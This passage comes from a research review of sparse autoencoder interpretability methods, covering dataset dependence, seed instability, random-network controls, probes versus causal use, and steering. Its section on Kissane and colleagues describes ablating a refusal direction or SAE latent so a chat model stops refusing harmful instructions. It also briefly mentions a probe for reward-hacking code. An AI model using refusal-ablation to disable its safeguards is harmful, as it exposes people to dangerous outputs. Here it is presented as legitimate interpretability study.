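Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't solve the problem. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Representation biases* that the small network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last layer are irrelevant to its behaviour. Most of the weight would go to those irrelevant dimensions. Experiments that change the activations and measure the effect on the output are better evidence, but researchers usually choose what to change with tools like PCA, which favour high-variance directions. They may then correctly confirm that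 the easy feature matters and never test the hard one.

Lampinen and colleagues also give an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step of the calculation is systematic, yet the intermediate values are designed to reveal nothing about what they stand for, which shows that computation does not require a readable format. The method is too slow for most practical uses, and they suggest that practical limits like this may push neural networks towards more readable activations.

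### Feature splitting as a use of capacity

What a dictionary contains depends on more than variance. The dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and training tends to use each one for whatever reduces the average loss most. That depends on how often the latent would fire and how much error it would remove each time.

Suppose that the word "the" makes up 5% of tokens and that its activations fall into two groups, each at a distance of 0.5 from their shared average. One latent that points at the average leaves a squared error of 0.25 each time the word occurs. Two latents, one for each group, leave no error, so the second latent reduces the average squared error per token by 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. Suppose also that another concept occurs once in 100,000 tokens and leaves a squared error of 100 whenever no latent covers it. A latent for this concept would reduce the average by only 0.001.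 A spare latent would therefore reduce the error more than ten times as much by splitting "the" as by covering the rare concept.

The split doesn't reduce sparsity, because only one of the two latents fires on each "the". Feature splitting can therefore give a dictionary over a hundred latents for a single common word while it still has none for rare concepts. As the dictionary grows, further splits of "the" reduce the reconstruction loss by less and less, and eventually the rare concept gets a latent of its own.

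The sparsity penalty can also distort the broad latent that remains. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "snake". Both should fire on "snake", but the penalty is lower if the "snake" latent's direction also includes the first-letter component. The broad latent then stays off for that word, so its label has an unexpected exception. Researchers call this feature absorption.

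If the network processes "the" differently in legal and mathematical texts, splitting may bring the latents closer to the units it uses. But splitting would still save 0.0125 even if later layers ignored the difference, and representing the rare concept would still save 0.001 even if that concept decided whether a chatbot refuses a dangerous request.

### The training text

Refusal is a real example of such a concept. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. The SAEs had the same design, with 32,768 latents each, and each was trained on 400 million tokens of text. One was trained on the Pile, a large general text dataset, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a dataset of chatbot conversations.

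Earlier research had found a refusal direction in chat models by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless instructions from the average at the end of harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations makes a model much less likely to refuse, so Kissane and colleagues could check the dictionaries against a direction they knew the network used.

It took more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the SAE trained on chats. The researchers also removed individual latents' directions from the model while giving it 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chat SAE's best latent prevented refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction, and more effectively than removing the Pile SAE's best latent. The chat SAE's latent seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, such as the word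 "bomb", and not specifically to harmful requests.

The standard scores barely reflected this problem. Each SAE explained about 81% of the variance on the kind of text it was trained on, and the Pile SAE still explained 75% on chats. The researchers guess that harmful instructions are too rare in general text to justify using one of the SAE's limited latents for them.

The study also included SAEs trained on the base model, which is Qwen before its chat training. An SAE trained on the base model with chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile. The training text therefore mattered more here than which network produced the activations. The study covers one small model, one SAE design and one SAE for each combination, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But the two original SAEs were trained on the same layer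 of the same network, so the missing refusal latent can't be evidence that the network lacks the feature.

### Assumptions built into the design

The form of the encoder also limits what a latent can pick out. A ReLU latent fires when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers is above a threshold, so it fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose three concepts produce activations near 1, 2 and 3 on a line. One latent can isolate the first concept and another the third, but no latent can isolate the second, because any latent that fires on it also fires on the first or the third.

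*What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out what this means for several designs. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs work well only for concepts that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. (JumpReLU SAEs set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold.) TopK SAEs need concepts to lie at different angles. They also use the same number of latents for every input, although some concepts take up one dimension and others many.

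In tests on artificial clusters of points, the ReLU and JumpReLU designs had no latent that responded selectively to a concept surrounded by others. TopK SAEs reconstructed a concept badly when it had more dimensions than the number of latents allowed to be active. The researchers built an alternative, SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to a learned point. The number of active latents can vary between inputs. SpaDE handled both problems, and it learned more selective latents in a small language model trained on artificial languages and in DINOv2, an image model from Meta.

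Hindupur and colleagues recommend choosing a design to suit the shape of the data, and don't expect any one design to be best everywhere. Choosing this way could describe the activations better, but SpaDE, like the older designs, still learns by reconstructing them.

### Different runs, different latents

A random seed sets the weights an SAE starts training from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in this seed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a counterpart in the other run. ReLU SAEs with the sum-of-strengths penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break up activations, but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

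More training data makes latents more reproducible, even when the usual scores hardly change. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3 8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million. They paired each latent with a single partner in the 500-million-token SAE, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7 (identical directions have a similarity of 1).

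At 25 to 50 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the 500-million-token level, and even 5 million tokens left only a modest gap. Scores for finding a known concept in a single latent were also similar at every budget. Some other scores, such as those for removing a model's knowledge of a topic, went up and down without a clear trend. The latents changed much more:

| SAE on Gemma 2 2B | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
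|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK, latents shared with the 500-million-token run | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU, latents shared with the 500-million-token run | 28% | 41% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents across many tokens. At 5 million tokens, both pairing methods chose the same partner for 67% of its latents, so the two dictionaries were at least partly related. But a partner could be a poor match. In one example from a ReLU SAE, a latent that fired on medical words was paired with one that fired on mathematical expressions and code. Even two fully trained SAEs differ considerably in Paulo and Belrose's results, so the right target for these percentages is probably below 100%.

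Latents that point the same way may still fire on different inputs, so Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared how matched latents affect the network's output. The study used image models, DINOv2 and Google's SigLIP, in three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size. For each combination, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each SAE and paired each sampled latent with its closest match in each of the other four, which gave 2,560 pairs. Li then removed each sampled latent's contribution and, in a separate run, its partner's. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes in the output was at most half the size of the first change.

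| Model and layer | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used SAEs with random dictionary directions, so a lenient test doesn't explain the passes. Similar directions were necessary for a pair to pass, but not sufficient. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with closely matching encoder and decoder directions failed.

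Li also tried to predict the result without running the later layers, by using squared distance to compare the vectors that the two latents add to the activations. This test was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each combination. As in Picozzi's ablations, squared error usually predicted the effect on the output well. But in one pair, the two latents changed the activations in similar ways and the output in clearly different ways, and this persisted on images that Li hadn't used before. Later layers can magnify a small difference if it lies in a direction they are sensitive to.

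SAEs trained with different random seeds learn different dictionaries, so we can't assume that any single run has found a fixed list of features that the network uses. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs will come to agree as the training data grows if all the best solutions contain the same features and training finds one of those solutions. Disagreement can therefore come from too little data, from training that stops at a poor solution, or from several different dictionaries that score equally well. The network itself could have definite features in all three cases.

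The massive activations show how much of the instability can come from the method. In the affected models, SAEs with different seeds reconstructed the dominant direction from different sets of latents, and on average 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no match in another. Delisle and Tan removed that direction before training the SAEs and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. Without any change to the networks, the share of the top 50 latents that matched across runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

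Unstable latents aren't necessarily meaningless. Gerasimov and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that these latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, but lie together in small groups of dimensions that do recur across seeds. Different runs may therefore produce different axes for the same space. Li tested whether combinations of latents could make up for this by fitting a weighted sum of all the latents in a second SAE to the contribution of one latent in the first. This rarely helped when the single best match was poor. A shared space may not be enough to reproduce a latent's effect, because that effect also depends on when the latent fires.

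But agreement between runs doesn't show that the network uses what they agree on. In the example with u and v, every run with room for only one direction would keep u, whatever its seed, and so would miss nearly all of what determines the output.

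## Controls with random networks and random dictionaries

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and have latents that are easy to describe without capturing anything the network learned. Researchers can check for this by repeating the measurement on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the score is just as high, a high score on the trained network isn't evidence of learned computation.

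*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this idea into a statistical test. The title alludes to a brain-scanning experiment in which a careless analysis found apparent brain activity in a dead fish. For interpretability, the equivalent of the fish is a network with random weights. Suppose researchers apply a method to one trained network and B random ones, and c of the random ones score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is

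p = (1 + c) / (B + 1)

With 19 random networks, p is 0.05 if none of them reaches the trained network's score, and 0.35 if six do. A small p-value makes it unlikely that random computation alone produced the score, but it doesn't show that the network uses what the method found.

Researchers have run two kinds of control on SAEs. In one, they train the SAE on a network with random weights. In the other, they keep the trained network but fix part of the SAE at random values.

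### SAEs trained on random networks

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before any training. For the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. For the third, they did the same but kept the trained token vectors and output matrix.

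They also needed a case in which an SAE should fail, so they fed the trained model a new random vector at every position in place of the token's usual one. The same token therefore never produced the same input twice.

All the main SAEs were TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token, trained on 100 million tokens. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each latent. They then scored the descriptions by fuzzing, a variant of automated interpretability scoring in which the same model received text snippets with some tokens marked and predicted from the description whether the latent had fired on those tokens.

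The fuzzing scores for trained and random models were much closer to each other than to those of the noise control. Explained variance followed broadly the same pattern. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens gave similar results, so the results aren't due to too little SAE training. The cross-entropy scores were uninformative because a random model predicts text very badly whether it runs on its own activations or on reconstructions.

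The description scores also changed little with the quality of the dictionary. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained a deliberately poor SAE with only twice as many latents as the activation has dimensions, and four active at a time. It explained clearly less variance than the standard SAE, but its latents got similar description scores.

The first version of the paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned. In the current version, Heap and colleagues argue more narrowly that a high average description score isn't enough to prove that SAEs capture something extra in trained models, though they don't deny that SAEs do this.

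### How random weights preserve the structure of text

An untrained network can have describable latents because its input is already structured. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few directions from a long list, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying x by W changes the directions from the columns of D to those of WD but leaves z unchanged, so Wx is a sum of as few directions as x. An SAE trained on Wx therefore has the same kind of structure to find as one trained on x, even if W is random.

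In a language model, the simplest structure of this kind is token identity. A random model still gives every occurrence of "papers" the same starting vector, and the residual stream normally carries that vector forward. A latent aligned with that vector will fire on "papers" and be easy to describe. The noise control removes this regularity by giving the word a different vector each time it occurs.

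Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested whether random feed-forward networks preserve sparse structure. They generated artificial data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. SAEs could describe these data much more sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. The researchers then passed both the data and the noise through a random two-layer network. This made the difference much smaller, and SAEs could describe even the processed noise fairly sparsely. Part of the sparsity that SAEs find may therefore come from the network's architecture rather than from the text or training.

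Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in full transformers. Their noise control suggests that repeated token vectors matter a lot, because SAEs reconstructed the control's activations much less well. But that control used a trained network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of random layers.

### Measures that separate trained networks from random ones

Latents from trained and random networks differ in what they respond to. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its activation evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of log 8, about 2.1. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In random models, it was generally lower, and the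 latents did not become more complex in later layers.

Some latents in the trained model fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions, whereas latents in the random models generally had worse descriptions if they fired on more tokens. Averaging the description scores hides this difference. In the trained Pythia-6.9B, for example, a latent at layer 8 fired on words such as "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. In the model before training, a latent at layer 16 fired on "Fest" in the names of festivals. After the researchers replaced all the weights with random ones, a latent at layer 20 fired on "Stark", whether it came from Starkville or Tony Stark.

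Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on layer 10 of Pythia-1B with several tests from SAEBench. The trained model's SAEs did much better than the random model's at sparse probing, in which a classifier recognises a concept from only one or a few latents. They also did much better at a test that removes latents to stop a classifier from relying on one concept, such as gender, instead of the intended one, such as profession. Their description scores were only slightly higher. The random model's SAEs scored higher on a test of whether removing the latents for one class disrupts only that class's probe. Karvonen and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the random model's probes were less accurate even before any latents were removed.

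A probe on the raw activations, with no SAE involved, reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. So at least some of the sparse probing gap probably comes from the activations rather than the SAEs. The result on the random model also shows how much a classifier can read from an untrained network.

Agreement between SAE runs separates trained networks from random ones more sharply. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 from different random seeds. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and called a latent stable if it had a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 52% of latents were stable, and about 10% had a match in at most 5% of the other SAEs. When they repeated the procedure on GPT-2 with random weights, the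 stable share fell sharply, although descriptions of the latents could still score highly.

Unstable latents also contribute little to the trained model's predictions. But Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for whole groups of latents, so a particular stable latent may still have no effect.

Methods other than SAEs can pass a random-network control too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a method that looks for concepts in small sets of individual activation numbers, without training a dictionary. Its average detection score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.76 to 0.84 on trained Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models and 0.60 to 0.68 on random versions of them. The random models scored above chance because tokens with similar starting vectors stay similar after random processing. When the method searched without being told what to look for, it found nothing in the random Qwen and Gemma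 models. In random Mistral it found one incoherent group of tokens, including "widely", "itched" and "installed".

### Random dictionaries for a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the network alone and restricted the SAE. They first released the paper in February 2026 and revised it in November. It compares ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

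- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary directions are random and never change, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine when each latent fires are random and fixed, and the dictionary directions learn.

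The researchers tested these on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with three kinds of score. For interpretability, GPT-4o mini wrote and scored descriptions of 200 latents from each SAE. For sparse probing, a classifier had to recognise a concept from the single most useful latent. For causal editing, they changed some of the latents on a word and checked the model's answers. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that Parisians speak French.

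The paper's main comparison is for layer 12 of Gemma. The best baseline scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures come from different baselines, however. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 are more mixed:

| SAE | Gemma, explained variance | Gemma, probing | Gemma, editing | Llama, explained variance | Llama, probing | Llama, editing |
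|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

On Gemma, the frozen decoder came closest to the fully trained SAE on probing but did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each score, across both models, two SAE designs and two ways of drawing the random values. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Each result used only three seeds, so some of the other differences may be real but too small to detect. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines in general "match" the trained SAE,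 but the gaps are small for dictionaries that are supposed to be random.

The editing scores are less informative than they look. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect would get about 0.5. Every SAE on Llama scored close to that. One frozen decoder on Llama explained none of the variance and was at chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same design. The test can better distinguish between dictionaries on Gemma's layer 12, and the frozen decoder's score there, 0.554, isn't far above 0.5.

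### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder gives the strongest editing result, but it can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. So a latent almost certainly can't point exactly along the feature. But it can still turn towards it. If r is a latent's starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to it, the direction

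0.8r + 0.6f

satisfies the restriction and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Tightening the restriction so that directions had to keep a similarity of 0.95 with their starting points reduces this freedom, allowing a similarity of about 0.31 with such a feature. Explained variance on Gemma then fell to 0.691, but the probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. These scores depend surprisingly little on where the dictionary directions point, though even in this version the directions aren't fully random.

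An autoencoder with a frozen decoder can still learn, because its encoder is trained. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and not on the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction. A trained encoder could therefore detect a real concept even if the latent's direction is meaningless. In the main experiments, the researchers also drew the frozen decoder's directions to match the overall spread of real activations, so the directions weren't completely arbitrary. This raised explained variance on Gemma from 0.43 to 0.57.

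The frozen encoder is the stricter control for interpretability because it keeps the weights that determine when latents fire constant. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Training the encoder therefore makes latents much easier to describe.

Even so, the frozen encoder scored 0.638 on probing, well above the chance level of 0.5. One reason is that the test picks the best latent for each concept from tens of thousands, and some will match the concept by luck. Editing also involves selection, because the researchers train a mask to choose which latents to change, and a large random dictionary can contain a usable set. Fully trained SAEs had a somewhat clearer advantage on Gemma when the probing classifier could use five latents, scoring 0.849 against 0.797 for the best baseline.

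### A test with known features

The true features of a real network are unknown, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and trained four SAE designs on them. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The recovered features were mostly the most frequent ones, which the reconstruction loss favours.

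TopK was the exception, recovering 99.9% of the features when all were equally likely to be active and 43% when some were more common. The poor results therefore don't apply to SAEs in general, even in this artificial setting. Heap and colleagues' SAEs also recovered the features of their own artificial data almost perfectly, given enough latents and the right sparsity penalty.

In this test, the features occurred independently of each other, which is unlikely in text. Korznikov and colleagues also tried the same designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial data with correlated features. They found the dictionary direction most similar to each true feature and averaged those similarities. With 100 latents active, TopK explained 95% of the variance and had an average similarity of 0.83. The other three designs explained 84–89%, but their average similarities were only 0.38 to 0.50.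 High explained variance can occur with poor recovery here too, and the designs rank in partly the same order as before.

On Gemma, frozen TopK SAEs were about as competitive with their fully trained counterpart as frozen SAEs of other designs were with theirs. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to language models. But they infer this from scores that, by their own argument, can't show whether a dictionary has found real features. A TopK SAE that had recovered many of Gemma's features might score no better on these tests.

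### Weak tests, weak dictionaries or easy tasks

The two controls give fairly firm evidence that the usual scores are too weak to validate a dictionary. Description scores hardly changed for a deliberately poor SAE, and the editing score barely separated a useless dictionary from a trained one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* draws this conclusion in its ICML abstract. The abstract of its November revision goes further and suggests that current SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's mechanisms, although the paper's discussion describes the results as a critique of evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs.

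The stronger conclusion, that SAEs themselves are bad at finding features, depends mostly on the artificial data. It holds there for some designs but not others, and nobody knows which artificial data most resemble a language model's activations.

A random dictionary may also be good enough for these tasks. A latent can roughly track whether a text is in French without matching the direction that the network itself uses. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder may learn to pick a few suitable directions from a very large random set, but they haven't confirmed this. If they are right, the dictionary's scores on such tasks are accurate but aren't evidence about the network's own units.

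Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data and report the gap on each score separately. A large gap would be better evidence that the dictionary has learned something from the activations, but it could still have learned structure that the network doesn't use. In the earlier example of a block that approximates x² with ten neurons, training creates nine directions that no later layer reads. A random network wouldn't contain that calculation, and a random dictionary would be unlikely to match those directions, so a dictionary that found them could do well against both controls.

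A latent could be useful to a trained network even if an SAE finds a similar one in a random network. For example, random networks have latents for single words such as "papers", but a trained network's predictions clearly depend on which word it has just read, so it could still use a latent for "papers".

Most of the scores couldn't settle either case, because they don't involve the later layers. Causal editing does run those layers, but it changes a set of latents that researchers selected for their joint effect. A good result shows that the set can control the model's answer, but not that the model normally uses any one of those latents to produce it. Experiments that ablate latents individually can test that.

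## Telling information that is present from information that is used

Researchers raised this question about probes years before they raised it about SAEs. A probe can read a property from a network's activations even if later layers don't use it. Researchers test whether later layers use the property by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. There are several ways to change the activations, and they sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about whether the network uses the same direction.

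### What a probe shows

A probe's accuracy doesn't reliably measure what the activations contain, because a probe is a trained model and can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task for grammar, each word gets a random label instead of its part of speech and keeps that label wherever it occurs. The network never learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them.

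*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, defines a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. For example, a probe that scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of 5 percentage points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang found that simple probes for parts of speech were about as accurate as more flexible ones, and more selective.

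The right control depends on what a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The real probes beat the controls by an average of about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so their predictions relied on more than position.

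Selectivity is still evidence only about the activations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar and colleagues, 2020) tested directly whether a model uses a property. The researchers removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, and measured how its word predictions changed. They found that high probe accuracy for a property didn't mean that the model used it to predict words.

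### The latents behind a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the same idea to individual SAE latents. They gave Gemma 2 9B Instruct, a chat model, true and false statements about topics such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. They told it to answer incorrectly, and it replied "True" or "False". On these prompts, their probe, a single direction at layer 20, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

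The researchers then ranked the 16,384 latents of an SAE for that layer in two ways. One ranking used alignment with the probe. With fᵢ for a latent's strength and dᵢ for its direction, the reading of a probe with direction w is approximately

w · a ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

and the researchers ranked latents by the size of w · dᵢ. The other ranking used the model's own output. For each latent, they calculated how fast the margin between the "True" and "False" logits changes with the latent's strength, ignored the sign, and averaged over statements.

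The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 latents and 22 of their top 200. That is far more than the roughly 0.6 and 2.4 expected by chance, but still only about 12% of each list.

Next, they removed latents' contributions from the activations and counted how often the model's answer changed. They compared latents near the top of both rankings (shared), those near the top of only the probe's ranking (probe-only), and random latents. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the changes weren't a sign of general breakdown.

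| Test | Shared | Probe-only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 13.0% with 16 latents, 26.9% with 54 | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Average of five resamples, 23 latents | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Held-out statements, 28 latents | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

The paper's abstract compares "up to 27%" with 6% and 1%, which makes the gap look bigger than it is. The 27% comes from removing 54 latents, while the other two figures appear to come from sets of 16. With 16 shared latents, the rate was 13%. The held-out test is the most demanding, because the researchers chose the latents using one half of the statements and tested their removal on the other half. Removing shared latents still changed more answers in that test, about 98 of 800, but removing probe-only latents changed about 68, so they also seem to affect the model's answers.

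Removing shared latents didn't make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues take this imbalance as a sign that the latents carry a signal in favour of "True". That is plausible, but the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the removal. If every answer had been equally likely to change, about 89% of the changes would still have been from "True" to "False", compared with the 96% they found.

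A further comparison makes the result clearer. The researchers trained a mask to select the latents that contribute most to the probe's reading, taking both alignment and strength into account. All the sets of latents in this table have 16 members:

| Ablated part of the activation | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% | not reported |
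| Latents selected by the mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared latents | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Latents with the highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random latents | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The mask uses no information about later layers, yet the latents it selects have almost as much effect as the whole probe direction. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests. The probe found a direction that the model uses, and its reading was a good guide to the latents responsible. Ranking latents by alignment alone was the weak step, as Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge.

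Part of the reason is that alignment ignores how strongly a latent fires. Suppose latent A has an alignment of 0.9 and an average strength of 0.1, while latent B has an alignment of 0.3 and an average strength of 5. A contributes 0.09 to the probe's reading and B contributes 1.5, but A ranks higher. The gradient ranking has the same weakness, because removing a latent that barely fires hardly changes the activation, however sensitive the output is to that latent. The size of the change to the activation doesn't explain everything, though. Removing the 16 most aligned latents took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared latents, but changed half as many answers.

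Even removing the whole probe direction left more than 80% of the answers unchanged. A probe can therefore separate true from false statements almost perfectly while its direction affects only a minority of the model's decisions.

The choice of probe can also affect which latents seem important. Tiwari and colleagues left out a second probe, fitted by logistic regression, because its most heavily weighted latents depended on how strongly training penalised large weights. Every version had a training accuracy of at least 98%. But of all the latents in the top 30 of either the most heavily penalised version or the unpenalised one, only 7% were in both.

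An SAE may also lose the signal that a probe uses. On Qwen3 8B, the researchers tried the same method with a probe that detects code that passes visible tests without solving the task. The SAE's reconstruction kept only 26% of the probe's margin. Removing the latents most aligned with the probe changed about a third of the probe's predictions on reconstructions, but almost none on the real activations.

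### Latents that detect and latents that promote

Researchers also choose latents without a probe, usually by reading the texts that activate them. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) show in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* why this can fail for steering, which means strengthening a latent during a run to push the model's text towards a concept. Among SAE latents, they distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it writes.

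Their two scores start from a list of 20 tokens for each latent. To get the list, they use the logit lens, which multiplies the latent's direction by the model's output matrix as if no layers remained, and keep the tokens with the highest logits. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on the list.

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add ten times the strength of the most active latent to the latent they are testing. They then find the listed token that the model ranks highest. With r for its rank in a vocabulary of size V and p for its probability, they calculate

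(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the value from an unchanged run. A latent scores close to 1 if strengthening it makes the model almost certain to produce one of its listed tokens.

Arad and colleagues measured 100 latents in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. One latent in layer 8 fired on forms of the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and almost no output score. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had come just before. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

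Filtering out latents with low output scores made steering work better. The average number of listed tokens in the generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 with the strictest filter, while random sets of the same size made no significant difference. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the filter raised the SAE score for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07. The paper measures its headline gain of two to three times from AxBench's own SAE scores, which are lower than the unfiltered scores given here.

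A low output score isn't evidence that the model doesn't use a latent. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and Arad and colleagues suggest that they may have intermediate roles. For example, such a latent might affect which positions a later attention block attends to without promoting any particular word. A high score shows that the latent can change the output, but not that it normally does, because strengthening a latent this much can push the activation far outside its normal range.

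Steering and ablation also depend on different properties of a latent. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents pointing in nearly the same direction as a probe tend to steer about equally well. This is compatible with the weak ablation results for the latents most aligned with the truth probe. A latent's usual strength matters little in steering, because the researcher decides how much of its direction to add, but it limits the effect of ablation, which can remove only what is already there.

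### Strong effects that vary with the context

Even when a latent clearly matters, its effect may differ from one input to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They used three SAEs of different designs, each with about 65,000 latents, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

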